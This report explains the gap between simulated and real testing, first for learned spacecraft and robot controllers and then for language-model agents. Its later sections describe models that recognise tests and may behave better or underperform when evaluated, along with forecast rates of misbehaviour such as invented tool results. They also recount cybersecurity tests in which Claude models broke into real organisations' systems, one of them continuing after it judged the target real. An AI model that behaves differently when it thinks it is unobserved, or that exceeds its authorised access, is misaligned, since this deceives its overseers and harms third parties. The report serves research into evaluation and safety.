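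The ground is even harder to predict. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) describes three surprises. When the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft reached the asteroid Bennu, the surface was so rocky that the planned laser-based navigation seemed too risky for touchdown, so the mission team switched to an experimental camera-based method. On Mars, the InSight lander's heat probe never reached its target depth, probably because the soil held together less well than expected. The Perseverance rover's first attempt to collect a rock core failed because the rock crumbled to powder. A more detailed simulation would have helped only if someone had given the simulated ground the right properties.

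Ageing is difficult to test because a spacecraft may travel for ten years before it does its main work, and a test of the same length would delay the launch by ten years. Engineers can speed up wear in a test chamber, but they then have to assume that fast wear resembles slow wear.

Simulators also tend to leave out how one part of a spacecraft affects another. Agia and colleagues found detailed simulators for single subsystems, such as power or navigation, and simpler ones that cover several, but they knew of none that combined models of all the core subsystems. The small spacecraft in their simulated asteroid mission has 80 watt-hours of battery capacity and a 50-watt transmitter. A controller that kept the antenna aimed at Earth but turned the solar panels away from the Sun could pass every pointing test, yet the transmitter alone would drain full batteries in about 1.6 hours.

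Their own simulation included power, pointing, navigation and communication, but not heat. It also gave the software the exact positions and orientations of the spacecraft and the asteroid, which no real mission would have. They add that most of the simpler simulators have not been validated against real data. Their list of these simulators includes Basilisk, which both the InnoCube team and Hobbs and colleagues used, so flights of learned controllers are also useful tests of the simulator.

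### What laboratory rigs add and distort

Ground rigs replace some of these assumptions with real equipment but introduce their own errors. Hardware-in-the-loop tests reveal wiring, timing and interface problems, but they still simulate the satellite's motion. If that simulation uses the wrong moment of inertia, adding real wheels does not correct it. Hobbs and colleagues had not yet used their rig to inject faults or to measure the force the wheels produced.

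Such a rig can also simulate a rotation that never happened, if it calculates the satellite's motion from the reported wheel speed and that reading is wrong. During one InnoCube test, the reported speed of a wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute, but the satellite's orientation did not change. A real jump of that size would have set the satellite turning at about 6 degrees per second, based on the inertias that Djebko and colleagues give.

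Engineers can put an air bearing and its mock satellite inside a cage of electrical coils that imitates the Earth's magnetic field. Gravity still acts on the mock-up, however. Suppose a model with InnoCube's mass of 4.2 kilograms has its centre of mass one tenth of a millimetre to the side of the pivot. Gravity then exerts a torque of

4.2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.0001 m ≈ 0.0041 newton-metres

This torque is about twice the maximum that one of InnoCube's wheels can produce. A controller that would have worked in orbit could therefore fail on the bearing because the model was slightly out of balance.

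Flat granite tables are better suited to testing docking and other contact between spacecraft. A robot floating on air over the table can slide in only two directions and turn about one axis, while a free-flying spacecraft can move in three directions and turn about three axes.

Robotic arms can carry model satellites through all these motions, but they follow a simulated path, so they reveal little about how the real spacecraft would move. Hobbs and colleagues value them mainly for adding real noise and for testing sensors, especially cameras. Engineers sometimes compress an hour in space into a minute in the laboratory. At that speed, an arm that responds a tenth of a second late adds a six-second delay to the simulated mission.

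For some missions, no suitable hardware testbed is available. VISORS, a planned space telescope, depends on two small satellites staying aligned to within centimetres while 40 metres apart. Bell and D'Amico report that its main hardware testbed could represent only one of them. The team therefore could not use it to test how the two would work together, and simulation was the practical alternative.

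### A network that chose where to point

Hobbs and colleagues tested a learned controller in most of these stages and then in orbit on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite roughly the size of a shoebox. The network had to keep a sensor pointing in a commanded direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. These goals came into conflict as the Sun's direction shifted during the test. The network chose target orientations, and the satellite's attitude-control system carried them out.

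The team first trained the network with textbook equations of motion, then used the same equations to search for combinations of conditions that might make it fail. Next, they tested it in Basilisk with a model of the actual satellite. When they moved the software onto the flight processor, they found that the network was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, so they reduced the rate. They also found an error in the calculation of the target orientations.

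Both problems concerned how the network's decisions became commands, and neither required a better model of space. This supports testing the complete software even when the simulated physics is simple. For the next stage, the team added a copy of the satellite's attitude-control board. They describe that stage as a check on hardware integration and do not attribute a particular correction to it.

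In orbit, the network turned the sensor away as the Sun approached and kept the required 45 degrees between them. About 1,250 seconds into the test, this took the sensor more than 30 degrees from its commanded direction, which broke the pointing requirement. The designers intended this tradeoff because avoiding the Sun was more important than following the commanded direction.

The simulations reproduced this behaviour closely. The attitude error was usually below 5 degrees, and the largest discrepancies occurred while the satellite was settling after a large turn. A separate statistical model, fitted only to simulated runs, also predicted that performance would decline. Its forecast began to fall at about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the satellite failed to meet its pointing requirement.

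This is good evidence that the simulator represented the satellite's motion accurately in that test. It is weaker evidence that the team could have predicted the flight, because they ran the simulations for the comparison after the flight, using its actual starting conditions. The decline was also comparatively easy to anticipate, since it followed from the known path of the Sun. The comparison does not show whether the statistical model would warn of a failing wheel.

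### Training in simulation, turning in orbit

InnoCube's network commanded the reaction wheels directly. In the network's first flight test, in October 2025, the satellite took 114 seconds to settle to within one degree of its target about every axis. Universität Würzburg called the test a world first for a satellite controller of this kind. An earlier European project, HOPAS, had planned to let a learned agent adjust a conventional controller on the OPS-SAT satellite, but full closed-loop control never got beyond simulation and ground tests.

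In December, after retraining the network for new safety limits, the team commanded the same 120-degree turn six times in a row. They later simulated the sequence for comparison. These are the times the satellite took to settle within one degree:

| Turn | Simulation (seconds) | Orbit (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 38 | 92 |
| Second | 38 | 66 |
| Third | 36 | 44 |
| Fourth | 38 | 96 |
| Fifth | 38 | 74 |
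| Sixth | 36 | 44 |
| Average | 37 | 69 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the network would reach the target and hold it, but its predicted time was off by a factor of almost two, and it missed nearly all the variation between turns. If the mission had required every turn to finish within a minute, all six would have passed in simulation, but four would have failed in orbit.

Djebko and colleagues attribute such differences to conditions they had not modelled. The wheels were unreliable at low speeds, and in another test one wheel did not respond to the network's commands for several seconds and then suddenly sped up. The team could have added this behaviour to the simulator and retrained the network, but chose not to because they wanted to find out whether the network could handle it without being trained on it.

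The network coped well with the wheels, but another surprise fell within the conditions it had trained for. InnoCube was more magnetic than expected, and the team had planned to cancel the effect with two sets of electromagnets but could use only one for safety reasons. The simulator had already varied the error in this correction by up to 25% about each axis, which was enough to cover the loss. The network's success therefore came partly from the wide range of training conditions, and only partly from an ability to handle something absent from them.

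The real measurements also had a weakness, because the satellite estimated its orientation by adding up readings from its own gyroscopes, with no star tracker to check them. A constant gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees per second would accumulate to 1.2 degrees in two minutes. The satellite could then appear to be within one degree of the target when it was further away. Djebko and colleagues assessed only how well the network controlled the satellite relative to these readings, which required no absolute reference, so the result does not establish that the satellite pointed that accurately in space.

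The network settled within one degree in all 13 turns across two sequences, while InnoCube's ordinary controller did so in only three of seven turns in one sequence and two of six in the other. This does not show that learned control is better, because the ordinary controller's designers had a much looser requirement, 17 degrees for the most demanding task, and had not tried to achieve high performance. Thirteen successes also do not rule out frequent failures, since a controller that failed one turn in five would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 13.

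### A free-flying robot on the space station

Five months before InnoCube's first test, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used a learned controller to fly a robot inside the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The robot was one of NASA's Astrobees, a cube about 30 centimetres wide that moves by blowing air with fans. The controller, a neural network, calculated the force and torque to apply from the robot's speed, rate of rotation, and distance and angle from the target.

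*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's training, which used 10,000 simulated robots at once and 22 levels of difficulty, with growing variation in the target and the robot's mass. A manoeuvre succeeded if the robot finished within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of the target. The network succeeded in about 92% of simulated trials at the normal mass. A version trained without the gradual increase in difficulty succeeded in fewer than 10%, so how engineers train a network in a simulator can matter as much as the simulator's accuracy.

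The team then tried the network in NASA's Astrobee simulator and on a robot floating above a granite table. In the table tests, the robot drifted sideways and turned slightly off course, as it had in simulation, but stayed within the limits. Tests with and without an attached arm showed that the network could handle a change of mass. The table prevented three kinds of motion, so the tests could not show how the network would control them.

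The flight test on 27 May 2025 lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres: leaving the dock, turning, moving short distances and trying to dock again. When leaving the dock, the robot stopped slightly short, whereas in simulation it had gone slightly too far, but both results were within the allowed error. Chapin and colleagues judged the network less accurate than Astrobee's ordinary controller, although for the flight they compared it with a simulated run of that controller.

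The first docking attempt failed. The robot's software detected that the position error had exceeded its limit and handed control back to the ordinary controller, which held the robot still. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues could not determine from the available data why the first attempt failed, but they suspected that the robot had misjudged its position because the station was moving.

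One failure in eight manoeuvres neither confirms nor contradicts the simulation. If the true success rate were 92% for each manoeuvre, the chance of at least one failure in eight would be about 49%. But seven successes in eight would also be unsurprising for a much less reliable controller, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. The manoeuvres also differed in difficulty, so they are not a good sample for estimating a single success rate.

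Stewart and colleagues nevertheless believe their other simulated results would have held on the station, where they did not have time to test them. In one of those results, a network trained with larger changes in mass did slightly better in simulation than the one they flew. The successful flight makes their belief plausible, but it did not test that network or changes of that size. The failed docking is another reason for caution. It may have involved the estimate of the robot's position, which the training simulation gave the network without using the station's cameras.

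All three flown networks were frozen while in use, and each did a short task with well-understood physics. They pointed satellites or flew a small robot inside the station, and another mechanism could limit the damage if they failed. None had to choose a landing site, dig into soil or work out why a spacecraft was losing power. The flights provide strong evidence that learned control can transfer from simulation to space, but little evidence about these harder tasks.

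### Failures that ground tests missed

Conventional spacecraft software provides more examples of what simulations leave out. Bell and D'Amico cite the Starling mission, a group of satellites whose software had problems in orbit because it ran out of memory. Other missions have had problems because operations took an unexpected amount of time or ran in an unexpected order. A simulator of orbital motion can be extremely accurate and still miss such faults if it does not model the spacecraft's computer.

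By the usual accounts, two well-known spacecraft failures arose from conditions that ground testing had missed. In 1999, Remote Agent, an experimental program controlling NASA's Deep Space 1, stopped because two of its processes were waiting for each other. The deadlock depended on a coincidence of timing that had not occurred in ground tests. In 2016, Europe's Schiaparelli lander rotated so sharply under its parachute above Mars that a motion sensor reached the limit of its range. The resulting error led the computer to calculate an altitude below ground level, and it released the parachute while the lander was still kilometres above the surface.

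In 2023, the Japanese company ispace lost Hakuto-R Mission 1 during its descent to the Moon. As the lander passed over a crater rim, the measured altitude changed so abruptly that the software rejected a correct reading. The lander then ran out of fuel several kilometres above the surface. In January 2024, the Mars helicopter Ingenuity flew over smooth sand that gave its camera-based navigation too few features to follow. It landed hard and damaged its rotor blades, which ended its flights.

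None of the four cases involved a learning system. Remote Agent was an artificial intelligence program, but it reasoned from models that engineers had written. The cases therefore show how tests can omit a condition, but provide no evidence about how learned behaviour fails. The same omissions can affect a learned controller, which can also exploit errors in the simulator used to train it.

In principle, a simulator could have included all of these conditions by varying the timing more widely, rotating the lander faster, putting a crater rim beneath its path or removing the features from the sand. The failures therefore support broader simulation as well as real tests. Bell and D'Amico broadened their simulator by adding memory limits. Such additions help the next mission only with conditions that someone already knows to include.

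### "Test as you fly" in places nobody has seen

Spacecraft engineers try to prevent such surprises by following the rule "test as you fly". A team should test the hardware and software it will launch, operating them as it will during the mission, in conditions as close as possible to those in flight. The rule is hard to follow for a spacecraft that will change its behaviour after arriving somewhere unknown.

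Ono and colleagues argue that exploring the outer Solar System will require spacecraft that can adapt during a mission. NASA learned about Mars through 22 missions, with later designs drawing on earlier findings. The journey to Mars takes six to eight months, and a launch opportunity comes every 26 months. Reaching Saturn's moons takes about ten years, so a similar series of missions there could take centuries. Ono and colleagues propose sending one or a few spacecraft that would begin with low-risk work, such as taking pictures from orbit, and then adapt themselves for landing, drilling or travelling underground.

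To allow this, they want software to control as many functions as possible. For example, the shape of a dish antenna fixes its radio beam, but software can change the beam of a phased-array antenna. They also reject the usual practice of designing a spacecraft to just meet a fixed list of requirements, because it assumes engineers can specify the spacecraft's behaviour in advance. The same reasoning undermines a strict version of "test as you fly", since engineers cannot reproduce terrain that nobody has seen, and the software the spacecraft uses to land may not exist at launch.

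Much of the rule would still apply, however. Engineers can still test the computer, radio and motors in vacuum and cold, and they can test each setting of an adaptable component. But ten components with four settings each have more than a million combinations, far too many to test on real hardware. Simulation could cover many more of them, though it would still depend on assumptions about the destination.

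Testing could be done in stages, some of them after the spacecraft arrives. The spacecraft sent to Bennu observed the asteroid's surface before it attempted to touch down, which gave engineers time to change its method of navigation. With a more adaptable spacecraft, engineers could likewise use new measurements to correct the simulator, then test each new behaviour before the spacecraft relied on it.

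Testing a new behaviour in simulation on Earth requires time and a good radio link, and a probe beneath the ice of a distant moon may have neither. The probe would then have to run the tests on its own computer, using a model based on a few local measurements. Agia and colleagues warn that detailed models may need more computing power than a spacecraft has, or information it cannot measure. A simpler model could run on board, but it might omit the feature that makes the new behaviour dangerous.

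Software cannot make up for every gap in a spacecraft's hardware. The Cassini spacecraft discovered a plume of material escaping from Saturn's moon Enceladus, and its operators later flew it through the plume several times. But its instruments could characterise only relatively light molecules, because nobody had expected to search there for signs of life. An adaptable mission needs equipment with abilities that may seem unnecessary at launch, and engineers have to test those abilities too.

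InnoCube provides some support for this approach, since a fixed network handled wheel behaviour that was missing from its training. But the network was doing the task it was trained for, on a satellite its designers knew well. Deciding how to drill into an unfamiliar surface is a much larger change. Staged testing is also difficult when the spacecraft has to take an irreversible step. It may be able to descend towards a small asteroid, back away and try again, but it may have enough fuel for only one landing on a large moon.

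## Evidence from language-model agents

InnoCube's network would return the same wheel commands for the same readings, whether they came from real sensors or a simulator. A language model also performs the same kind of calculation in a test as in use, but its input text often reveals that it is being tested, for example by reading like an exam question. The model may therefore behave differently in a simulation than in real use, even if the simulation is accurate in every respect that matters to the task.

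Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. "Recognition" here means only that the model's answers or internal signals distinguish tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that this awareness can bias a test in either direction. A model may behave well because it has inferred that it is in a test, which gives false confidence. It may also behave badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has consequences, which gives a false alarm. In tests of ability, it may deliberately underperform.

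Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it treats as real and 0.1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 99% of tests, the failure rate in testing will be

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%

If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the failure rate in use will be

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%

The test understates the real rate by a factor of 16.

### How well models recognise tests

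Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) were the first to systematically measure how well models distinguish tests from real use, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify each one. The usual score for this task is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

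Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. Scores also depended on how the questions were worded. Using a fixed set of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose the most effective questions for each model.

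Asking a model whether a transcript is a test may itself suggest that it is. If this suggestion raises all ratings equally, the AUROC stays the same, but the suggestion may affect ambiguous transcripts more than others. A model could also answer dishonestly. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without prompting, provided that it answers honestly.

Researchers can also check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it recognises a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of remarks about being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. The absence of such remarks proves little, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore examined the internal signals of six models, and in each one a simple classifier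 could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. A model that identifies a competition problem as a test may solve it exactly as it would for a student. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to recognition, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to doubt a safety test, though it does not measure the size or direction of the error.

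### Rehearsing a release with recorded conversations

One way to remove the signs of a test is to build it from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with its own models, using a method called deployment simulation that estimates a new model's behaviour by having it answer conversations that users had with an earlier one.

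OpenAI first draws a random sample of recorded conversations and removes identifying information. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for untracked kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI adds any it finds to its list. Another model counts how often each behaviour on the list occurs, and this rate is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

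The simulation stops after one reply, so it does not require simulating the user's reaction. It is therefore not a closed-loop test and shares the limitation of the shadow decisions that Porter and colleagues proposed for military aircraft. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, file attachments and the company's coding product. The main results therefore provide little evidence about agents that do long tasks.

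The method largely removed the signs of a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled seem to have come from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. The researchers also measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test or discussed how its work would be overseen. On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

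This comparison favoured the method because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remain even after another model rewrites up to the last nine messages. However, their comparison included models from different companies, and successive OpenAI models may be harder to tell apart.

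### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared forecast and observed rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three releases, for a total of 60 forecasts. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a twofold error counts equally for common and rare behaviours.

This high correlation is weaker evidence for the simulation than it appears, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the observed rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 replies. The published rates for that release give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2. In the formal comparison, the simulation did better than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better.

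The simulation was more useful for behaviours that did change. Where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On a smaller set of comparisons involving prohibited content, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while a collection of difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses for testing was right in seven. For GPT-5.4, these rates per 100,000 replies include some of its best and worst forecasts:

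| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning had marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that invented tool results would triple. It also predicted that misuse of the browser as a calculator would almost disappear, but this roughly tripled too, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who relied on that forecast might have stopped working on a problem that was getting worse.

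The calculator behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulation of that release and found that the audit would have revealed the behaviour beforehand. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common behaviour. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were in use. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release, the day before they first looked at the real results. They later corrected errors in two of the comparison figures. They disclosed all of this, but OpenAI supplied the models, conversations, graders and analysis.

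Outsiders can use the method, though less accurately. Williams and colleagues tried it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. An independent group could therefore make a rough check, but it would need the developer to publish the real rates to find out how accurate the check was.

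### Environment error and conversation-mix error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live service, or because people talk to the new model about different things. After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by also simulating its replies to its own users. Let F be the forecast made from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the simulated rate from GPT-5.4's conversations, and R the real rate. Then

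F / R = (S / R) × (F / S)

S and R come from the same kind of conversations, so a difference between them points to the environment. F and S come from the same simulated environment, so a difference between them reflects the mix of conversations. If the environment doubled the rate and the older conversations halved it, the two effects would cancel and the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

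The largest errors came mostly from the environment. Without them, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation produced replies through different software from the system that serves real users. They have since changed this but have not yet shown that the change improved a later forecast.

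A reality gap can therefore arise even when the system's environment consists entirely of text, and real conversations do not remove it. As with the robots that slid along virtual walls, finding the fault required a comparison with real use.

### Simulated tools

The environment is much harder to reproduce when an agent uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times during a task, and each result depends on what has already changed. Testing an unreleased model on live systems would risk the harm it is meant to predict.

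Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to a coding agent. A judge based on GPT-5.4 received a real and a simulated continuation of the same opening and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

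The team then gave the simulator the original task record, so that a command identical to one in the record could return the original result. They also gave it a copy of the code from the time of the task, where it could run many commands for real, as well as access to a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. When the simulator had all these aids, the judge chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

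This shows that the judge could not tell simulated responses from real ones, but not that the simulated responses were correct. If a simulated command reported that 212 files had been deleted when the real number was 221, both numbers might look equally plausible. GPT-5.4 also powered both the simulator and the judge. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models can share weaknesses. The judge may therefore have missed errors that a different model or a programmer would notice.

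The original task record also becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old model's. Traffic simulations that replay recorded cars have the same weakness. The simulator has the least evidence when the agent does something new, which is often when testers most need an accurate response.

### Simulated users

Developers often have a language model play the user in tests that last several turns. Two groups of researchers checked this practice by having people carry out the same tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. The agent has to change an order or a booking according to the company's rules, and a program then checks whether the database is correct.

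*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but it succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated users made the work easier by supplying the necessary details early and staying cooperative when the agent made mistakes. About 29% of people's messages were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% for simulated users based on GPT-4o.

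Better language models were not reliably better at imitating people. When one simulator was told how real customers behave, some features of its messages became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its results became a poorer match for the agent's success with people.

The automatic database check was another source of error. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. For example, an agent that correctly refuses a forbidden refund may have done its job even though the customer gets nothing. Testing with real users instead of simulated ones would not fix this problem if the check measures the wrong outcome.

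In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to use an agent for 18 shopping tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on whether the agent had succeeded zero, one, two, three, four or five times in five attempts with a simulated user. Its average success rate in simulation was therefore 50% by design, and with American participants it was 45.2%.

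Those averages are close partly because larger errors in opposite directions cancel out. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. The average error across the six difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points. Some of this error is probably due to chance, because the same five simulated attempts determined a task's difficulty and served as its simulated result. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five attempts about a third of the time.

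Results also depended on who the users were. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation was less accurate for the second group. A simulated user that represents the average customer would hide this difference. Changing the model that simulated the user while keeping the same agent could also change the success rate by almost nine percentage points.

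Participants in both experiments were playing a part. Someone who has really lost a parcel may be angrier, or give up sooner, than someone paid to pretend. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents on a broad range of tasks, then checking a smaller, varied set of tasks with people. Badithela and colleagues used the same paired approach for a robot arm. For language-model agents, its results would hold only for people and tasks like those in the sample.

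### Screening agents at Nubank

A company may only need to decide which version of an agent to try with real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank makes this choice for agents that help customers in Brazil with their payment cards. Simulated customers talk to the agent, and a model generates responses in place of the bank's systems, so no real card is cancelled or reissued.

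The researchers compared the simulator's scores with those from real conversations for four versions of an agent already in use. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions this is very weak evidence. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.77 to 0.99, and a random ordering would do at least as well one time in six. A simpler simulator, built by prompting a language model directly, did worse and ranked the best version last.

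The simulated customers were far too talkative. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22.4% of simulated ones. Experts who did not know which conversations were real correctly identified 42 of 50 real ones and 35 of 50 simulated ones. Evidently, a simulator can help to rank agents even when experts can usually tell its conversations from real ones.

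Nubank then used the simulator to develop a new agent that handles a wider range of requests. The fifth version transferred customers to a human unnecessarily in 16% of simulated conversations, down from 22.4% for the first. In a live trial, the fifth version raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points, and customer satisfaction rose sharply. However, the trial compared it with the older agent it was replacing, not with the first version, so the trial did not test the improvement the simulation had predicted.

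The researchers also screened 29 configurations of freely available models in over 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live trial, the configuration they chose raised the share of customers served without a person by a further 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. The process therefore led to a good choice, but the trial does not show that the simulator ranked the candidates correctly, because customers never used the rejected ones.

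Screening also saved time. The average interval between versions fell from 21.2 days for the older agent to 4.4 days for the new one, though other differences between the projects may have contributed. Alcobaça and colleagues do not claim that the simulation can replace a live trial. The simulation does not test the bank's actual systems, including their delays and the lasting effects of each action. Zhan and colleagues' household agents passed every simulated trial, then failed under conditions of this kind.

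### When a test reaches the real world

A simulated satellite cannot affect anything outside its simulator, but a software agent issues ordinary computer commands, which can affect a real company instead of a simulated one if the test machine can reach the real company's systems. The agent may then treat a real system as part of the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that the review followed OpenAI's disclosure, earlier the same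 month, that its own models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

The three Claude models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Opus 4.7 gained access to one organisation's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning eventually identified the target as real in all four runs, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

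Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that doing this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and never reconsidered. The third model, an internal research version, also treated its targets as simulated at first. After it compromised one organisation's application, it found evidence that the target was real and stopped.

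Anthropic notes that only the most recent of the three models stopped, but warns against drawing firm conclusions because the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models faced different tasks and evidence. The account also comes from the company itself, and a model's written reasoning may not fully explain what it did.

Even so, the incidents show a drawback of making tests more realistic, which is that a model can infer less from the fact that something looks real. Testers add convincing details so that a model will behave as it would in use. Anthropic points out that such details are common in cybersecurity tests, so a realistic target is not clear evidence to a model that it has reached a real one. The models had also been told that nothing they met could be real, which made the problem worse.

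Testers therefore cannot rely on a model to notice when a test has gone wrong, and Opus 4.7's runs show that noticing may not be enough. Anthropic concluded that test environments need the same security as any other system in which its models run. It says the measures that could have prevented the incidents include checking every route to the internet before a test starts and monitoring the runs as they happen. It also thinks the models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems they were allowed to attack.

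## When the system changes after it was tested

Most of the experiments so far compared simulated and real tests of the same software. If the software changes after release, neither test was run on the version people are using. For example, a million miles driven on public roads with last year's network did not test this year's. Simulated tests are at least cheaper to repeat for each new version, provided that developers have time to run them before anyone uses that version.

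### Retraining, adaptation and memory

With scheduled retraining, developers train a new version, test it and then release it with its parameters fixed, as the InnoCube team did between flights. Online adaptation leaves no time for that testing, because the system adjusts its parameters while it works and uses the new values immediately.

An agent that stores memories also changes while it is in use. Suppose a developer tests a customer-service agent with an empty memory and supplies it to 1,000 shops, where it saves notes on each complaint and consults them later. After six months, each shop's agent has a different memory, and the developer hasn't tested the agent with any of them. The developer can copy a memory and test the agent with it, but the original keeps growing during the test. Erasing the memory restores the tested version, but also deletes anything useful the agent has stored.

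### How much an old test still proves

A test of the old version still says something about the new one if the two usually act alike. For a single decision,

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

where d is the share of situations in which the new version acts differently. If both versions do the same thing in the same situation, the result is the same. The new version can therefore fail only where the old one failed or where it acts differently.

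Suppose the old version passed 10,000 independent tests without a failure. By the same 3/n rule that gave the mileage for road deaths, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate was below about 0.03%. If an update changes 1% of decisions, the limit for the new version is

0.03% + 1% = 1.03%

The update may have made the system safer, but the old tests can no longer rule out a failure rate as high as 1.03%, which is 34 times the previous limit. Ten such updates could raise the limit to about 10%.

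Testers can recover most of the lost assurance by testing only the decisions that changed. If 300 randomly chosen changed decisions all turn out well, the failure rate among changed decisions is probably below 1%. The limit then falls to 0.03% + (1% × 1%) = 0.04%, though with slightly less confidence, because it combines two estimates. To find 300 changed decisions, testers would have to run both versions on about 30,000 situations, but comparing two outputs is much easier than judging whether a decision was right.

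Developers have to measure the 1% in representative situations. Suppose an update to a driverless car changes 0.1% of its decisions by day and 10% at night. If a tenth of its driving is at night, the update changes about 1.1% of all decisions. A developer whose recordings contain only 1% night driving would estimate 0.2%.

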